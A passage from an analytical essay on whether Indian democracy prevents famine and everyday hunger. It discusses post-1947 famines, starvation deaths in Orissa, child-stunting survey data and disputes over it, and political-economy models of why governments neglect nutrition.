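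But this comparison is too strict, because analysts apply the threshold to a particular area over a short period, not to a whole state over a year. Even the Bengal famine would fall below the threshold if its deaths were averaged this way. Sen's correction for unregistered deaths puts total deaths in Bengal in 1943 at about 2.9 million, which is roughly 48 per thousand people, or 1.3 per 10,000 a day.

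A state-wide average can hide a local disaster. Palamau district had about 1.2 million people. If two in every 10,000 had died there each day for three months, the district would have had 21,600 deaths. Assuming a normal death rate of 21 per thousand a year, that is about 15,300 more than usual. Those extra deaths would have raised Bihar's annual death rate by only about 0.3 per thousand.

Bihar's actual figures suggest that the state average hid local rises in mortality, though not necessarily on that scale. In Gaya the registered death rate was 24.6 per thousand in 1967 and 8.1 in 1968. District death rates have the same faults as the state's, but the more reliable infant mortality figures also vary widely between districts. In 1967 infant mortality was 31 per cent above its earlier trend in Palamau and 28 per cent above it in Gaya, but 25 per cent below it in Darbhanga, in the north. For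 the state as a whole it was within about 1 per cent of the trend, so the state figure alone gave no sign of the rises in Palamau and Gaya.

Researchers and journalists now use the word "famine" for some small events. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda notes that a much-publicised famine in Malawi in 2002 killed fewer than a thousand people. By that standard, it would be odd to deny that Bihar and Maharashtra had famines. Some people in India said so at the time. Deepak (1974), in *1972-73*, called that period the year of the great famine and reported that 8.3 million people were on relief works across the country in early May, compared with a maximum of 2.5 million in 1966–67. Higher attendance can mean either that more people were destitute or that relief reached more of them, though.

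### Starvation deaths in Kalahandi

Kalahandi, a drought-prone district in western Orissa (now Odisha), was well known for hunger by the early 1990s. Currie (1993), in *Food Crisis, Administrative Response and Public Action*, described extensive media coverage of starvation deaths, the sale of children and government neglect there. India Together's *Worst in a Hundred Years* reports that during a later drought, newspapers "once again" carried pictures from the area of bone-thin people and of exhausted women at railway stations with their children.

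These deaths are difficult for Drèze and Sen's theory because, unlike everyday hunger, they have made headlines. If bad publicity were enough to make governments act, Kalahandi should have had a lasting remedy long ago. In *Starvation and India's Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Dan Banik contrasts India's impressive response to sensational disasters with the "silent emergency" of undernutrition and starvation deaths during droughts. Banik explains in *Poverty, Inequality, and Democracy* that governments do react to reports from Orissa, but typically with short-term, improvised measures that win popularity or reward supporters. They have not kept up the long-term policies that would make people less vulnerable.

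Officials can also deny that anyone starved. In September 2009, a woman and two small children from one family died within four days in an Orissa village. India Together recounts that local media first reported starvation and later malaria. The father was partly paralysed after an accident and had no farmland, so hunger may well have contributed even if malaria was the immediate cause.

Politicians have used this uncertainty for decades. During the 1966–67 drought, the Indian government recorded 2,353 "alleged" starvation deaths, almost half of them in Bihar. It admitted 217 at one point, but then said these were suicides by "voluntary starvation". In 2001 the chief minister of Orissa blamed deaths on poisonous mango kernels, according to Frontline's *Hunger and democracy* (2001), but that does not explain why people were eating them. A few years later a minister told the national parliament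 that no state had reported a starvation death in three years, although the central government had sent five task forces to investigate press reports of such deaths during that time.

Starvation deaths seem to become less newsworthy when they recur. *Postcards from the Republic of Hunger* (Mohanty, 2010) says that a national newspaper reported about 50 hunger deaths over two or three years in Balangir, another poor district of Orissa. The local media largely ignored them, and officials did not order even a perfunctory inquiry. *The Malaise of Starvation Deaths* (Ray, 2019) reports that Goutam Behera, a disabled 17-year-old, died in July 2019 after five days without food in Nuapada, which was once part of Kalahandi. Drèze and Sen emphasise that starvation is dramatic, but perhaps it must also be unexpected to attract coverage. Editors may be little more interested in another death in a place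 already known for starvation than in an undernutrition rate that has not changed.

### When inaction pays

Plümper and Neumayer explain why it might be in an elected government's interest to let people starve. They assume the government wants as much political support as possible. If it does nothing, it loses the support of the hungry and of others who care about them. If it helps, other people bear the cost, because buying grain raises food prices elsewhere and relief works require taxes or debt. The government will do nothing if helping would lose it more support than it would gain. They think this is more likely when only a small share of the population is affected. Foreign food aid makes action easier, since taxpayers and consumers at home do not have to pay for it.

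The theory fits parts of what happened in Bihar. Plümper and Neumayer, drawing on Brass, report that the central government at first refused to accept how serious the crisis was. It considered the state government incompetent, although the Congress party ran both. Bihar eventually received about 2.5 million tonnes of grain, roughly half of what it had requested, and most of it came from the United States rather than the rest of India.

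The election gave the state's ministers a reason to avoid declaring a famine, but it also removed them from office, and their successors declared one. Voters may have been punishing the former ministers for the drought, but Congress also lost power in several other states that year.

A small number of victims cannot explain inaction by itself, because it also makes relief cheaper. If half as many people are hungry, the government risks roughly half as many votes but also has to buy only half as much grain. Inaction becomes more attractive as the numbers fall only if public anger shrinks faster than the cost of relief. This is plausible, since thousands of deaths can shock a whole country, while a dozen may go unnoticed outside the district. A government can also benefit from inaction if the victims have less political influence than the people who would pay for relief. Both conditions seem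 to fit Kalahandi better than Bihar, which had about a tenth of India's population.

Plümper and Neumayer also tested their theory using data on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. The results supported their prediction that democracies can have famine deaths but tend to have fewer than autocracies.

### Large famines and censorship

Alex de Waal, a famine specialist at Tufts University, compared famines with a measure of freedom of expression in the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025). The measure runs from 0 to 1 and comes from V-Dem, a research project that rates countries' political systems. De Waal counts Bihar and Maharashtra as famines, so his data contradict the claim that India had none after 1947. They still support a link between famine and censorship, because the deadliest famines, including those in China and North Korea, mostly occurred where people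 had little freedom to speak. Among the famines he compared, those in countries scoring 0.5 or more all killed fewer than 100,000 people, except for one in southern Sudan in 1988, when Sudan had a parliamentary government.

Maharashtra may be another exception, since Dyson's estimate of 130,000 deaths is above that limit. De Waal remarks that the famine there came just as India was descending into the Emergency, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties and censored the press. But the Emergency began in June 1975, so it cannot explain deaths in 1973.

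War and state collapse can cause both famine and censorship, so the pattern does not prove that a free press prevents famine. Censorship can also hide smaller famines. If 20,000 people starved under a strict dictatorship, researchers might never find out, and free countries would seem to have more than their share of small famines. The largest famines in free countries are unlikely to go unrecorded. If a million people had starved in one Indian state in the 1970s or 1980s, journalists and demographers would almost certainly have noticed.

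Drèze and Sen can therefore reply that their claim is about large famines. Sen has not always worded it so carefully. In 1994 he wrote that no "substantial" famine had ever occurred in a democracy with a relatively free press, but elsewhere he wrote that there had "never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy". Bihar and Maharashtra are serious counterexamples to the unqualified claim. They weaken the claim about substantial famines much less, although southern Sudan in 1988 remains a problem for it.

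The evidence supports only the narrower claim that no famine in India since 1947 has come close to Bengal's death toll. Smaller famines probably have occurred, and starvation deaths certainly did not end. Bihar and Maharashtra may not be the only cases, since Drèze also mentions an obvious failure of relief in Assam in 1974–75, when drought was not the cause and the usual warning system was likely to fail to detect the danger.

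Democracy was not the only reason famines stayed small. American grain was crucial in Bihar, and Plümper and Neumayer find it hard to say whether the Indian government would have prevented a much higher death toll without it.

Governments may have neglected Kalahandi partly because it had few victims. That cannot explain why they neglected everyday hunger, since nearly half of India's young children were underweight in 1998–99 and their parents made up a very large part of the electorate.

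## The objection that India's undernutrition is overstated or already falling

Drèze and Sen's account also assumes that everyday hunger in India is severe and that governments have let it continue. A defender of India's record can reply that undernutrition has fallen a good deal since Drèze and Sen first wrote. The economist Arvind Panagariya has gone further and argued that it was never as bad as the surveys indicated.

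### Six surveys of children's growth

India's sixth National Family Health Survey (NFHS-6) ran from May 2023 to December 2024, and the government released the main results on 29 May 2026. According to the fact sheets, the International Institute for Population Sciences' *National Family Health Survey (NFHS-6), 2023-24* (2026), 29.3 per cent of children under five were stunted, down from 35.5 per cent in 2019–21. In August a minister gave parliament the results of all six rounds, in the Ministry of Women and Child Development's *India's Rank in Global Hunger Index* (2026):

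| Survey | Ages | Growth standard | Stunting | Underweight | Wasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–93 | under 4 | older American | 52.0% | 53.4% | 17.5% |
| 1998–99 | under 3 | older American | 45.5% | 47.0% | 15.5% |
| 2005–06 | under 5 | WHO | 48.0% | 42.5% | 19.8% |
| 2015–16 | under 5 | WHO | 38.4% | 35.8% | 21.0% |
| 2019–21 | under 5 | WHO | 35.5% | 32.1% | 19.3% |
| 2023–24 | under 5 | WHO | 29.3% | 31.8% | 19.0% |

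The minister's answer noted the changes in age group but not the change in growth standard. Its stunting column appears to show a rise between 1998–99 and 2005–06, which probably did not happen. The Global Hunger Index's *India* (2026) gives a stunting rate of 50.0 per cent for children under five in 2000, which would mean that stunting fell slowly.

The last four surveys are comparable, and they span about 18 years. The final column below extends each trend to 2.3 per cent, the rate in a healthy population:

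| Measure | 2005–06 | 2023–24 | Average fall per year | Years to reach 2.3% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stunting | 48.0% | 29.3% | 1.04 points | 26 |
| Underweight | 42.5% | 31.8% | 0.59 points | 50 |
| Wasting | 19.8% | 19.0% | 0.04 points | about 375 |

Underweight fell from 53 to 47 per cent in the six years between the first two surveys. In 2004 Drèze called this pace of one point a year "sluggish". He estimated that at that rate India would need another 40 years to match China's nutrition levels of the time, and about 80 years for rural girls, whose underweight rate had fallen by only 3 points.

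Stunting has since fallen at almost exactly the pace that Drèze found sluggish, and underweight has fallen more slowly. By the WHO standard, 42.7 per cent of children under three were underweight in 1998–99. Had the rate fallen by one point a year, it would have been about 18 per cent by 2023–24, but it was still 31.8 per cent. The two figures cover different age groups, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of 14 points.

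Stunting in India has fallen slowly, but the number of stunted children has nearly halved since 2005–06, partly because families are having fewer babies. India had 60.6 million stunted children that year, 36 per cent of the world's total, according to the nutrition researcher Stuart Gillespie in *Myths and Realities of Child Nutrition* (2013), which the Right to Food Campaign republished. In NFHS-6, children under five made up 8.0 per cent of the population, or about 112 million in a country of 1.4 billion. At the latest stunting rate, about 33 million of them are stunted.

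Some other measures have improved too. Severe wasting (weight more than three standard deviations below the median for the child's height) fell from 7.7 to 5.2 per cent between the last two surveys. The share of women with a body mass index below 18.5 fell from 36 per cent in 1998–99 to 19.7 per cent in 2023–24. According to United Nations data reported in *Hunger declines, but still 100 million go hungry in India* (Shagun, 2026), the share of Indians who get too little food has more than halved since 2004–06.

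However, progress among adults seems to have stopped. Between the last two surveys, the share of women who were too thin rose by one percentage point, and the share of men who were too thin rose from 16.2 to 19.7 per cent. The share of women who were overweight or obese also rose over the same period, from 24.0 to 30.7 per cent, so an average would not show the increases at both ends.

### Taller children who weigh no more

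Between 2019–21 and 2023–24 stunting fell by 6.2 points, or about 1.6 points a year, the fastest decline between any two comparable surveys. Underweight fell by only 0.3 points, which is odd because taller children normally weigh more.

Indian children may really have grown taller and thinner, or the survey teams may have measured height more accurately. Random errors spread out the recorded heights, so some children who are tall enough appear stunted and some stunted children appear tall enough. When fewer than half of all children are stunted, the first mistake is usually more common, so sloppy measurement raises the recorded stunting rate.

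Suppose children's heights average 1.4 standard deviations below the WHO median, and the recorded heights have a spread of 1.5 standard deviations. About 34.5 per cent of the children will fall below the cut-off for stunting. If more careful measurement reduces the spread to 1.3, the share drops to 32.2 per cent, even though the children's actual heights are the same. The underweight rate would not change, because it doesn't depend on height.

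The weight-for-height figures give this idea some support. Severe wasting fell, and so did the share of children who were overweight, from 3.4 to 1.3 per cent. Fewer errors in measuring height would reduce both. Without the full survey data this is only a guess, and better measurement could not explain the whole fall in stunting since 2005–06, which had already reached 12.5 points by 2019–21. The latest results are also provisional, exclude Manipur and use a new method of choosing urban neighbourhoods. The 18-year trend is therefore a safer guide than the recent drop.

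### Panagariya's argument about height

In 2012 newspapers and politicians commonly said that nearly half of India's young children were malnourished, which Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had called a national shame. Panagariya (2012), in *The Myth of Child Malnutrition in India*, argued that the figure was an artefact of the WHO's method. He expected correct figures to show that India had no more reason to be ashamed of its child nutrition than of its life expectancy or infant mortality.

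Panagariya told an audience at the Carnegie Endowment (2013) that if the figure of about 50 per cent was right, India had worse malnutrition than every country in Sub-Saharan Africa but lower child mortality than nearly all of them. Chad had about the same stunting rate as India but far higher child mortality. Even Kerala, whose long life expectancy Sen admired, had a stunting rate much like that of Senegal or Mauritania. Malnutrition and child mortality usually fall together, so Panagariya concluded that something was wrong with the malnutrition figures.

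Panagariya's explanation was that healthy Indian children are genetically shorter than the children on whom the WHO based its standard. The stunting rate is very sensitive to such a difference because many Indian children are close to the cut-off. If heights in 2005–06 followed a bell curve with a spread of 1.6 standard deviations, lowering the cut-off by half a standard deviation, or about one and a half centimetres for an 18-month-old girl, would have reduced the stunting rate from 48 to about 36 per cent. Lowering it by a full standard deviation would have reduced the rate to about 25 per cent. Panagariya's argument therefore doesn't depend on a large genetic difference in height, but it still requires evidence that a difference exists.

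The WHO had looked for this kind of difference in its growth study of 8,440 children in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. It chose healthy children living in good conditions, whose mothers breastfed them and did not smoke. Gillespie points out that the Indian children in this group grew as well as the others. An earlier study, published in 1991, found that affluent Indian children also grew much like the American reference population.

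These studies show that some Indian children can reach the international standard, though a sceptic could say that the researchers picked unusual families. Panagariya cited work by the economist Alessandro Tarozzi, who found a lot of stunting even among the richest fifth of Indian households. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the richest fifth of a poor country includes many families of modest means, and money does not fully protect a child from a neighbourhood's bad sanitation. Mothers who were undernourished as girls may also have small babies even after their families become richer.

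Comparing siblings avoids much of this difficulty. In an analysis of more than 174,000 children from India and 25 African countries, published by VoxEU, firstborn Indian children were taller than firstborn African children. Indian children were shorter from the second child onward, and the gap grew with each later birth. Genes do not depend on birth order, so a general genetic difference between Indians and Africans cannot produce this pattern.

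Coffey and colleagues, including Drèze and Tarozzi, pointed out in *Stunting among Children* (2013) that Panagariya had no direct genetic evidence. They said he had attributed to genes whatever he could not otherwise explain, an argument that fails if he overlooked another cause. In one of the further replies quoted in *Is India's Child Malnutrition Problem Overblown* (2013), Rakesh Lodha and colleagues wrote that Indians are genetically diverse and overlap heavily with other populations, which makes a single national difference in height less likely.

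Panagariya also argued that only a thorough medical examination can establish whether a child is malnourished. Gargi Wable responded with blood test results, which showed that about 70 per cent of young Indian children were anaemic in 2005–06 and that about 60 per cent of those in rural surveys from the same period lacked vitamin A. These results make it hard to believe that most of the children were well nourished and merely small, though they do not prove that lack of food made them short.

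Arjun Gupta and colleagues, quoted in the same article, noted that a hospital can save a malnourished child from pneumonia without making her well nourished. Vaccines can likewise protect her from measles. India could therefore have fewer child deaths than Chad and just as many undernourished children. Gillespie also cites research within India that found a higher risk of death among undernourished children, even after the researchers accounted for the family's social position. If genes alone made Indian children short, their size should not predict their risk of death.

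The recent decline is further evidence against Panagariya's genetic argument. Stunting fell by 18.7 points in 18 years, too short a time for genes to have changed much. Unless better measurement produced most of that fall, at least a third of the children counted as stunted in 2005–06 were short for reasons that could change. The objection that undernutrition is falling therefore weakens the objection that it is overstated, because the more stunting falls, the less of it genes could explain.

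CEPR, a network of economists, reports that most scholars reject the genetic explanation. It also describes a "gradual catch-up", in which a population's height takes generations to respond to better conditions. Panagariya himself questioned whether policy should call a gap malnourishment if only future generations could close it. The catch-up argument is better than the genetic one. If it is right, undernutrition still causes the children's stunting, but part of the cause is their mothers' and grandmothers' undernutrition, which today's government can do little about.

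Panagariya was right to doubt the popular claim that India did worse than nearly all of Africa, though he was probably wrong about the reason. In Gillespie's figures, ten of the 17 countries with stunting rates above 40 per cent were in Sub-Saharan Africa and five, including India, were in South Asia. Gillespie judged the two regions broadly similar.

In November 2026, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported in *आंकड़ों में गड़बड़ी* on a study in the WHO's *Bulletin*, which found that the weight charts in India's anganwadis, the government's village childcare and feeding centres, leave out the upper half of the normal range. The researchers checked the weights of 209,043 children from the 2019–21 survey and found that 11.9 per cent were normal by the WHO standard but appeared above the normal range on the anganwadi charts. They estimated that this affects about 7.5 million children. The national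 survey's results don't depend on the printed charts, so the fault does not change them, but a worker who relies on a chart could tell a mother that her healthy child weighs too much.

### Missing results and rival figures

Soon after the NFHS-6 fact sheets appeared, critics noticed that the sheets had no figures for anaemia. Chatterjee (2026), in *India's Child Health*, pointed out that the section on infant and child mortality was also missing. Mallikarjun Kharge, president of the opposition Congress party, accused the government of deliberately hiding data that exposed its failures. Two days later the health minister, J. P. Nadda, replied that "half-knowledge is dangerous" and accused Kharge of reading the survey selectively.

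The Pioneer's *NFHS-6 indicators not omitted* (2026) reports that, according to health officials, the survey did not test for anaemia because they no longer trusted the finger-prick samples used in earlier rounds. They were leaving anaemia to a separate survey that takes blood from a vein. They referred critics to the official registration statistics for mortality.

The explanation is plausible, since blood from a vein gives a more reliable result. The survey teams still pricked adults' fingers to test for HIV and hepatitis, so they dropped the anaemia test because of concerns about its accuracy, not to spare people the needle. If the officials are right, there was no anaemia result for the government to hide. But the change is politically useful whatever the motive. Shagun reported that anaemia in India was rising. If the next figure is lower, it will be hard to tell how much of the fall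 is real and how much comes from the new method.

The government has a longer-running dispute over the Global Hunger Index, which European charities and a German research institute publish. In the 2026 edition, India ranked 100th of 122 countries, behind Bangladesh and Nepal and ahead of Pakistan (Outlook India, *India Ranks 100th In Global Hunger Index, Behind Bangladesh and Nepal*, 2026). Its score of 24.1 put it in the "serious" category, which runs from 20.0 to 34.9. Kadri (2026) reported in the Gujarati newspaper *Gujarat Samachar* that the government rejected the findings. In 2022, according to a headline in ThePrint, the government called the index an attempt to "taint country's image".

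In its August answer to parliament, the Ministry of Women and Child Development called the index "deeply flawed". It objected that three of the four components describe the health of children, not hunger in the whole population, and that the fourth is unreliable. The arithmetic of the score helps in judging this complaint. The index divides each component by a fixed maximum, multiplies by 100 and takes a weighted average:

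| Component | India, 2026 | Maximum | Weight | Points in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who get too little food energy | 9.8% | 80% | 1/3 | 4.1 |
| Stunting | 29.3% | 70% | 1/6 | 7.0 |
| Wasting | 19.0% | 30% | 1/6 | 10.6 |
| Deaths before age five | 2.7% | 35% | 1/3 | 2.6 |

More than four-fifths of India's score comes from the three components about children, and wasting alone contributes over two-fifths, so the ministry is right that the word "hunger" is misleading. The fourth component is also uncertain. A rate of 9.8 per cent would mean nearly 140 million people, while Shagun's report three months earlier put the number at about 100 million. But the rates for stunting and wasting are the same as those in the government's own survey, so the ministry cannot easily dispute the evidence that Indian children are undernourished.

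India's rank is a poor guide to progress because the number of ranked countries changes, and the Global Hunger Index (2025) warns that scores from different editions are not comparable.

The ministry has another source, the Poshan Tracker, a phone app in which workers at nearly 1.4 million anganwadis record children's measurements. Its June 2026 figures put stunting at 29.0 per cent, almost the same as in the survey, but underweight at 11.0 per cent, about a third of the survey's figure, and wasting at 3.0 per cent, less than a sixth of the survey's figure.

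A wasting rate of 3.0 per cent is close to the 2.3 per cent expected among healthy children. If both sources were right, India would have nearly eliminated wasting in the 18 months after the survey ended, having made almost no progress in the previous 18 years, while stunting hardly changed. The tracker is much more likely to be missing wasted children. Some may never come to an anganwadi, and the workers who weigh the others also run the feeding programme, so they may not want to record that it is failing.

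If the index used the tracker's wasting rate instead of the survey's, with everything else the same, India's score would fall to about 15 and the country would move from "serious" to "moderate".

A dispute in 2024 over "zero-food children" was also about a definition. Researchers used the term for children aged 6 to 23 months who had eaten no solid or semi-solid food and drunk no formula or animal milk in the previous day. The government objected that this ignored breast milk. Breast milk does nourish a baby, but from about six months it is no longer enough on its own. In NFHS-6 only 59.5 per cent of children aged 6 to 8 months received both breast milk and solid or semi-solid food, although this was up from 45.9 per cent. Down To Earth's *Don't waste the future* (2026) highlighted the survey's finding that only about 15 per cent of children aged 6 to 23 months had an adequate diet, which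 for a breastfed child includes at least four food groups. "Zero-food" may have been a bad label, but the government's own survey found that most children of this age eat poorly.

### Arguments about the figures as democratic feedback

These disputes suggest that everyday hunger now has a place in Indian politics. In a count from 2000, Drèze found no articles on health or nutrition on the opinion page of *The Hindu* over six months. In 2026 the leader of the main opposition party attacked the government over a nutrition survey within a week of its release, and a minister felt obliged to answer. The government made its official case against the Global Hunger Index in reply to a question from Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of parliament. Gujarati and Hindi newspapers also covered the index and the growth charts, so interest extends beyond the English-language press.

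But a rate is easier to dispute than a death. When people reportedly starved in Orissa, the state government could argue about the cause, but it had to explain why particular people were dead. A minister who dislikes a wasting rate of 19 per cent can cite one of 3 per cent, and few voters can judge between them. Journalists also struggle with these rates. After the release of NFHS-6, The Wire wrote that nearly two in five children were wasted, when the figure in the fact sheet was just under one in five. Readers would be unlikely to notice the mistake from what they saw around them.

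The figures also arrive late. The survey teams finished in December 2024, and the government published the results 17 months later, when some of the children measured had already turned five.

Both readings of the disputes are therefore partly right. The government would have little reason to contest the figures if nobody cared about them, so the disputes are evidence of some democratic feedback. But much of that feedback concerns the government's honesty and India's reputation. Kharge complained about missing results, but the government did publish the wasting rate, which had barely changed since 2005–06, when his own party was in power. Officials can answer a complaint like his by explaining the data better, without improving anyone's nutrition.

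The claim that India simply tolerates stunting is no longer fair. The rate has fallen in every comparable survey since 2005–06, and even if part of the latest fall is an error, tens of millions of children are taller than they would have been at the old rate. The claim is also too strong for underweight, although progress there has been slower than the pace Drèze criticised and nearly stopped after 2019–21. The trend in anaemia is still largely unclear.

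Almost one Indian child in five was wasted, or dangerously thin, in 2005–06, and almost one in five still is, although severe cases have become rarer. The ministry reports free grain for 791 million people and a school meal programme that covers 112 million children. In June 2026 its programme for small children and mothers gave extra food on at least 15 days to 57.5 million of its 85.4 million beneficiaries, while the remaining third or so received less or none. Spending on this scale is hard to describe as indifference, but it has not yet reduced the share of wasted children by even one percentage point.

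## The view that voters reward results they can see and credit

Even if newspapers printed India's wasting rate every day, voters might still not know whether to blame the government for it. A child's weight depends on government policy, but also on her mother's health, the local water supply, the price of lentils and whether she recently had diarrhoea. Voters can more easily judge whether the government is to blame for starvation during a drought, because they know that relief works can prevent it and can see whether any have opened.

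In *Democracy, visibility and public good provision* (2007), the economists Anandi Mani and Sharun Mukand built a theory of government neglect on this difference. They call a public good less visible if voters find it harder to judge the government's ability from the results they observe. They have in mind famine prevention and malnutrition prevention.

A good can have low visibility because its results are hard to observe, or because many things besides the government's ability affect them. Famine deaths are easier to observe than deaths from malnutrition, which are more numerous but scattered, because famine deaths are concentrated in one place and a few months. Literacy is easy to measure, but it also depends on parents and teachers, so voters can learn little about the education minister from how many people can read. Undernutrition has both problems. Drèze and Sen's argument about newsworthiness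 mainly concerns the difficulty of observing results. Better reporting could reduce that difficulty, but it would do much less to help voters judge how far the government is responsible.

### How voters judge ability in the model

Mani and Mukand imagine a government that holds office for one term and wants another. It first divides its money and effort between two goods. The result for each good is the sum of the government's ability, the effort it put into that good, and luck. Ability affects both results equally, but luck has more effect on the result for the less visible good.

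Voters see the results but not how the government divided its effort. Nobody, including the government, knows the government's ability. Voters subtract the effort they expected from each result and treat what remains as evidence of ability. They give more weight to the result that depends less on luck. If there is an election, they compare their estimate with the ability of an average challenger. They also consider the candidates' personal appeal, which covers anything from looks to ethnicity.

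The winner governs for a second and final term. With no further election to win, it makes no effort, so results in that term depend only on ability and luck. Voters at the first election therefore care only about ability and have no reason to repay past services.

The incumbent wants to stay in office with as little effort as possible. A unit of effort improves either result by the same amount, but voters infer more about the incumbent's ability from the visible one, so the incumbent puts more effort there. Voters allow for this, so on average the incumbent gains no reputation from the imbalance. The incumbent still has to favor the visible result, because a government that neglected it would look less able than it was.

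In this model, the incumbent divides its effort according to how much voters can learn about its ability from each result, regardless of what they want. It would favour the visible good even if voters had no use for it. A planner who cared about their welfare would instead put more into whichever good they valued more. This extreme conclusion depends on voters never rewarding a government simply for giving them something they value, and real voters may well do so. Still, the model explains how hunger could matter a great deal to people yet hardly affect elections.

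### A worked example

This example simplifies the model and uses invented numbers. Suppose that ability varies between governments with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and that luck adds a variance of 1 to the result for famine and 9 to the result for nutrition. A voter who looks at only one result should weight it by ability's share of the total variance, which is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 for famine and 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1 for nutrition. If the government does one unit better than expected on famine, the voter's estimate of its ability rises by 0.5. The same progress on nutrition raises the estimate by 0.1, so the government gets a fifth as much credit.

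In Mani and Mukand's model, voters look at both results together, which makes the difference larger. They weight each piece of evidence by 1 divided by its variance, which gives 1 for what they already believed about governments in general, 1 for famine and 1/9 for nutrition. Dividing by the total turns these into shares:

| Result | Variance from luck | Weight if voters see only this result | Weight if voters see both |
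|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Nutrition | 9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Famine's credit relative to nutrition's | | 5 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

If the cost of effort on each good rises with the square of the effort, and the two costs are independent, the government will put nine times as much effort into preventing famine as into improving nutrition, even if voters care about them equally.

Clearer figures could lead voters to give more weight to nutrition. If they cut the variance for nutrition from 9 to 3, a voter who sees only that result would give it a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.10. Conflicting figures, such as India's two official wasting rates, reduce the weight.

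Mani and Mukand also consider voters who want different things. Suppose better-off voters care about one good and can judge it well, while poorer voters care about another and judge it badly. If the weights for the two goods are 0.5 and 0.1, the poorer group must be more than five times as large before the government puts more effort into the good that group wants. A majority can lose out in a fair election because its members have worse information.

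### Why more democracy can widen the gap

Mani and Mukand measure democracy by the chance that the incumbent government must face an election, which represents how much its survival depends on its reputation. When that chance is higher, the government works harder overall but puts most of the extra effort into the visible good.

In a simple example, a government with a 50 per cent chance of facing an election might put 4.5 units of effort into preventing famine and 0.5 into nutrition. If the election is certain, the figures become 9 and 1. Nutrition gets twice as much effort, but the gap grows from 4 units to 8. If the two goods compete for the same staff or money, the extra work on famine can cancel out the gain for nutrition. In support, Mani and Mukand cite a cross-country study by Gauri and Khaleghian, which found lower immunisation coverage in democracies than in autocracies.

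This version of the model implies that the most democratic countries should have the widest gaps, but those countries do not usually neglect health or schooling. Mani and Mukand therefore changed one assumption. In the second version, a government's ability multiplies its effort on the less visible good, so an able government achieves more with each rupee it spends. What voters learn from the result then depends on how hard they think the government is trying.

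If voters think the government is making little effort to improve children's nutrition, they will attribute any improvement to a good harvest, since even a very able government achieves little without effort. The government would get no credit for trying, so it doesn't try, and the voters turn out to be right. If voters expect a serious effort, they will treat a good result as a sign of ability, which gives the government a reason to make that effort. Both situations are equilibria, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone. A country can stay in the low-effort equilibrium for decades even though its people would prefer the other one.

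The earlier numbers illustrate this too. Voters now estimate ability by dividing the result by the effort they expect. If they expect 1 unit of effort, luck has a variance of 9, and they give the nutrition result, seen alone, a weight of 0.1. If they expect 3 units, dividing by 3 reduces the variance of luck to 1, and the weight rises to 0.5. Any extra effort is also divided by 3, so the reward for a little more effort rises by less than the weight does, but it is still about two-thirds higher than when voters expect 1 unit.

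Suppose a country starts in the bad equilibrium, with no effort on nutrition. As elections begin to matter more, the government works harder only on preventing famine, and the gap widens. Beyond some intermediate level of democracy, elections matter so much that the government benefits from working on nutrition even if voters expect little. The bad equilibrium then disappears, effort on nutrition jumps, and the gap narrows.

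Mani and Mukand use the two equilibria to explain why Kerala and Sri Lanka did so much better than other places with similar elections. They suggest that publicity campaigns could raise voters' expectations, and that one good government might improve matters permanently by leading voters to expect more of later governments.

The model's two equilibria, however, can fit almost any record. A democracy that neglects nutrition can be placed in the bad equilibrium, and one that does well in the good one. The model can't be used to predict which to expect, or to tell whether India, which has held elections since 1951, is still at an intermediate level of democracy. An earlier version, *Democracy and Visibility* (Mani and Mukand 2000), presented evidence on more and less visible results in countries at different levels of democracy, but the published article leaves the effect on government spending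 for others to test.

The model fits China's famine of 1958–61 but not its progress against everyday hunger. In the model, a government that never faces an election makes no effort to prevent either. Mani and Mukand allow that a government may also care about results for their own sake. This would remove the contradiction, but China's progress would then depend on its leaders' aims, which the model does not explain.

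### Uninformed voters, unbelievable promises and social division

Voters who can judge results may still not vote for better nutrition if they don't believe any party will provide it. Keefer and Khemani (2003), in *Democracy, Public Expenditures, and the Poor*, begin with an imaginary election without this problem. All voters want the same things, know exactly what politicians have done for them and believe every promise, and no politician can favour some voters over others. A party must then promise the amount of public goods that is best for voters, because otherwise a rival could win by promising it.

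Keefer and Khemani, who were economists at the World Bank, argue that real elections differ from this in three ways. Voters lack information, so they cannot tell whether a bad clinic is the fault of the minister, the doctor or the budget. They also have good reason to doubt promises made to everyone, although a politician may be able to make believable promises to a narrow group. And where society is divided by caste or religion, many people vote for their own group's party however badly it governs. Keefer and Khemani think health and education suffer most because their quality is hard to judge and therefore hard to promise.

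Keefer and Khemani argue against the simpler explanation that poor voters prefer jobs and subsidies to services. They imagine a village of 30 families that can have either a teacher or one government job for a randomly chosen resident. If learning to read raises a child's lifetime income by 30 per cent, and the teacher educates one child from each family, the village gains nine lifetimes of average income (30 × 0.3). The job would have to pay about ten times the average wage to be worth as much.

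But this calculation assumes that the teacher will teach. When investigators made unannounced visits to schools in rural India, mainly in the north, almost two-thirds of the teachers were absent. Suppose villagers think the promise of a working school has only a one in ten chance of being kept. The promise is then worth 0.9 lifetimes of income to them, less than the one full lifetime of income added by a secure job at twice the average wage. The villagers may value education highly and still vote for the politician who offers jobs.

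Politicians can even use a school budget to provide jobs. Keefer and Khemani cite figures showing that salaries took about 94 per cent of India's public spending on primary education. They also report studies of landless people and members of the scheduled castes (historically treated as untouchable). When these groups gained their own representatives, they received more public money, but largely as government jobs and welfare payments rather than better schooling.

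Keefer and Khemani use the three failures to explain why Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, has much worse social services than Kerala. In their view, voters in Uttar Pradesh were less informed and more divided, and its parties' programmes were less believable. If a lack of information is the only problem, publishing each district's stunting rate should help. But if voters don't believe anyone will act on the figures, publishing them may only confirm voters' low opinion of politicians.

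According to Swaminomics' *Why do Democracies Remain Poor?*, the political scientist Ashutosh Varshney makes a related claim about poverty in general, that democracies favour direct measures, such as subsidies and reserved jobs, over indirect ones. A family knows when it has received a subsidy, while the benefits of an indirect measure take longer to arrive and are harder to trace to a politician. Varshney considers direct measures less effective, which would explain why poverty falls slowly in poor democracies.

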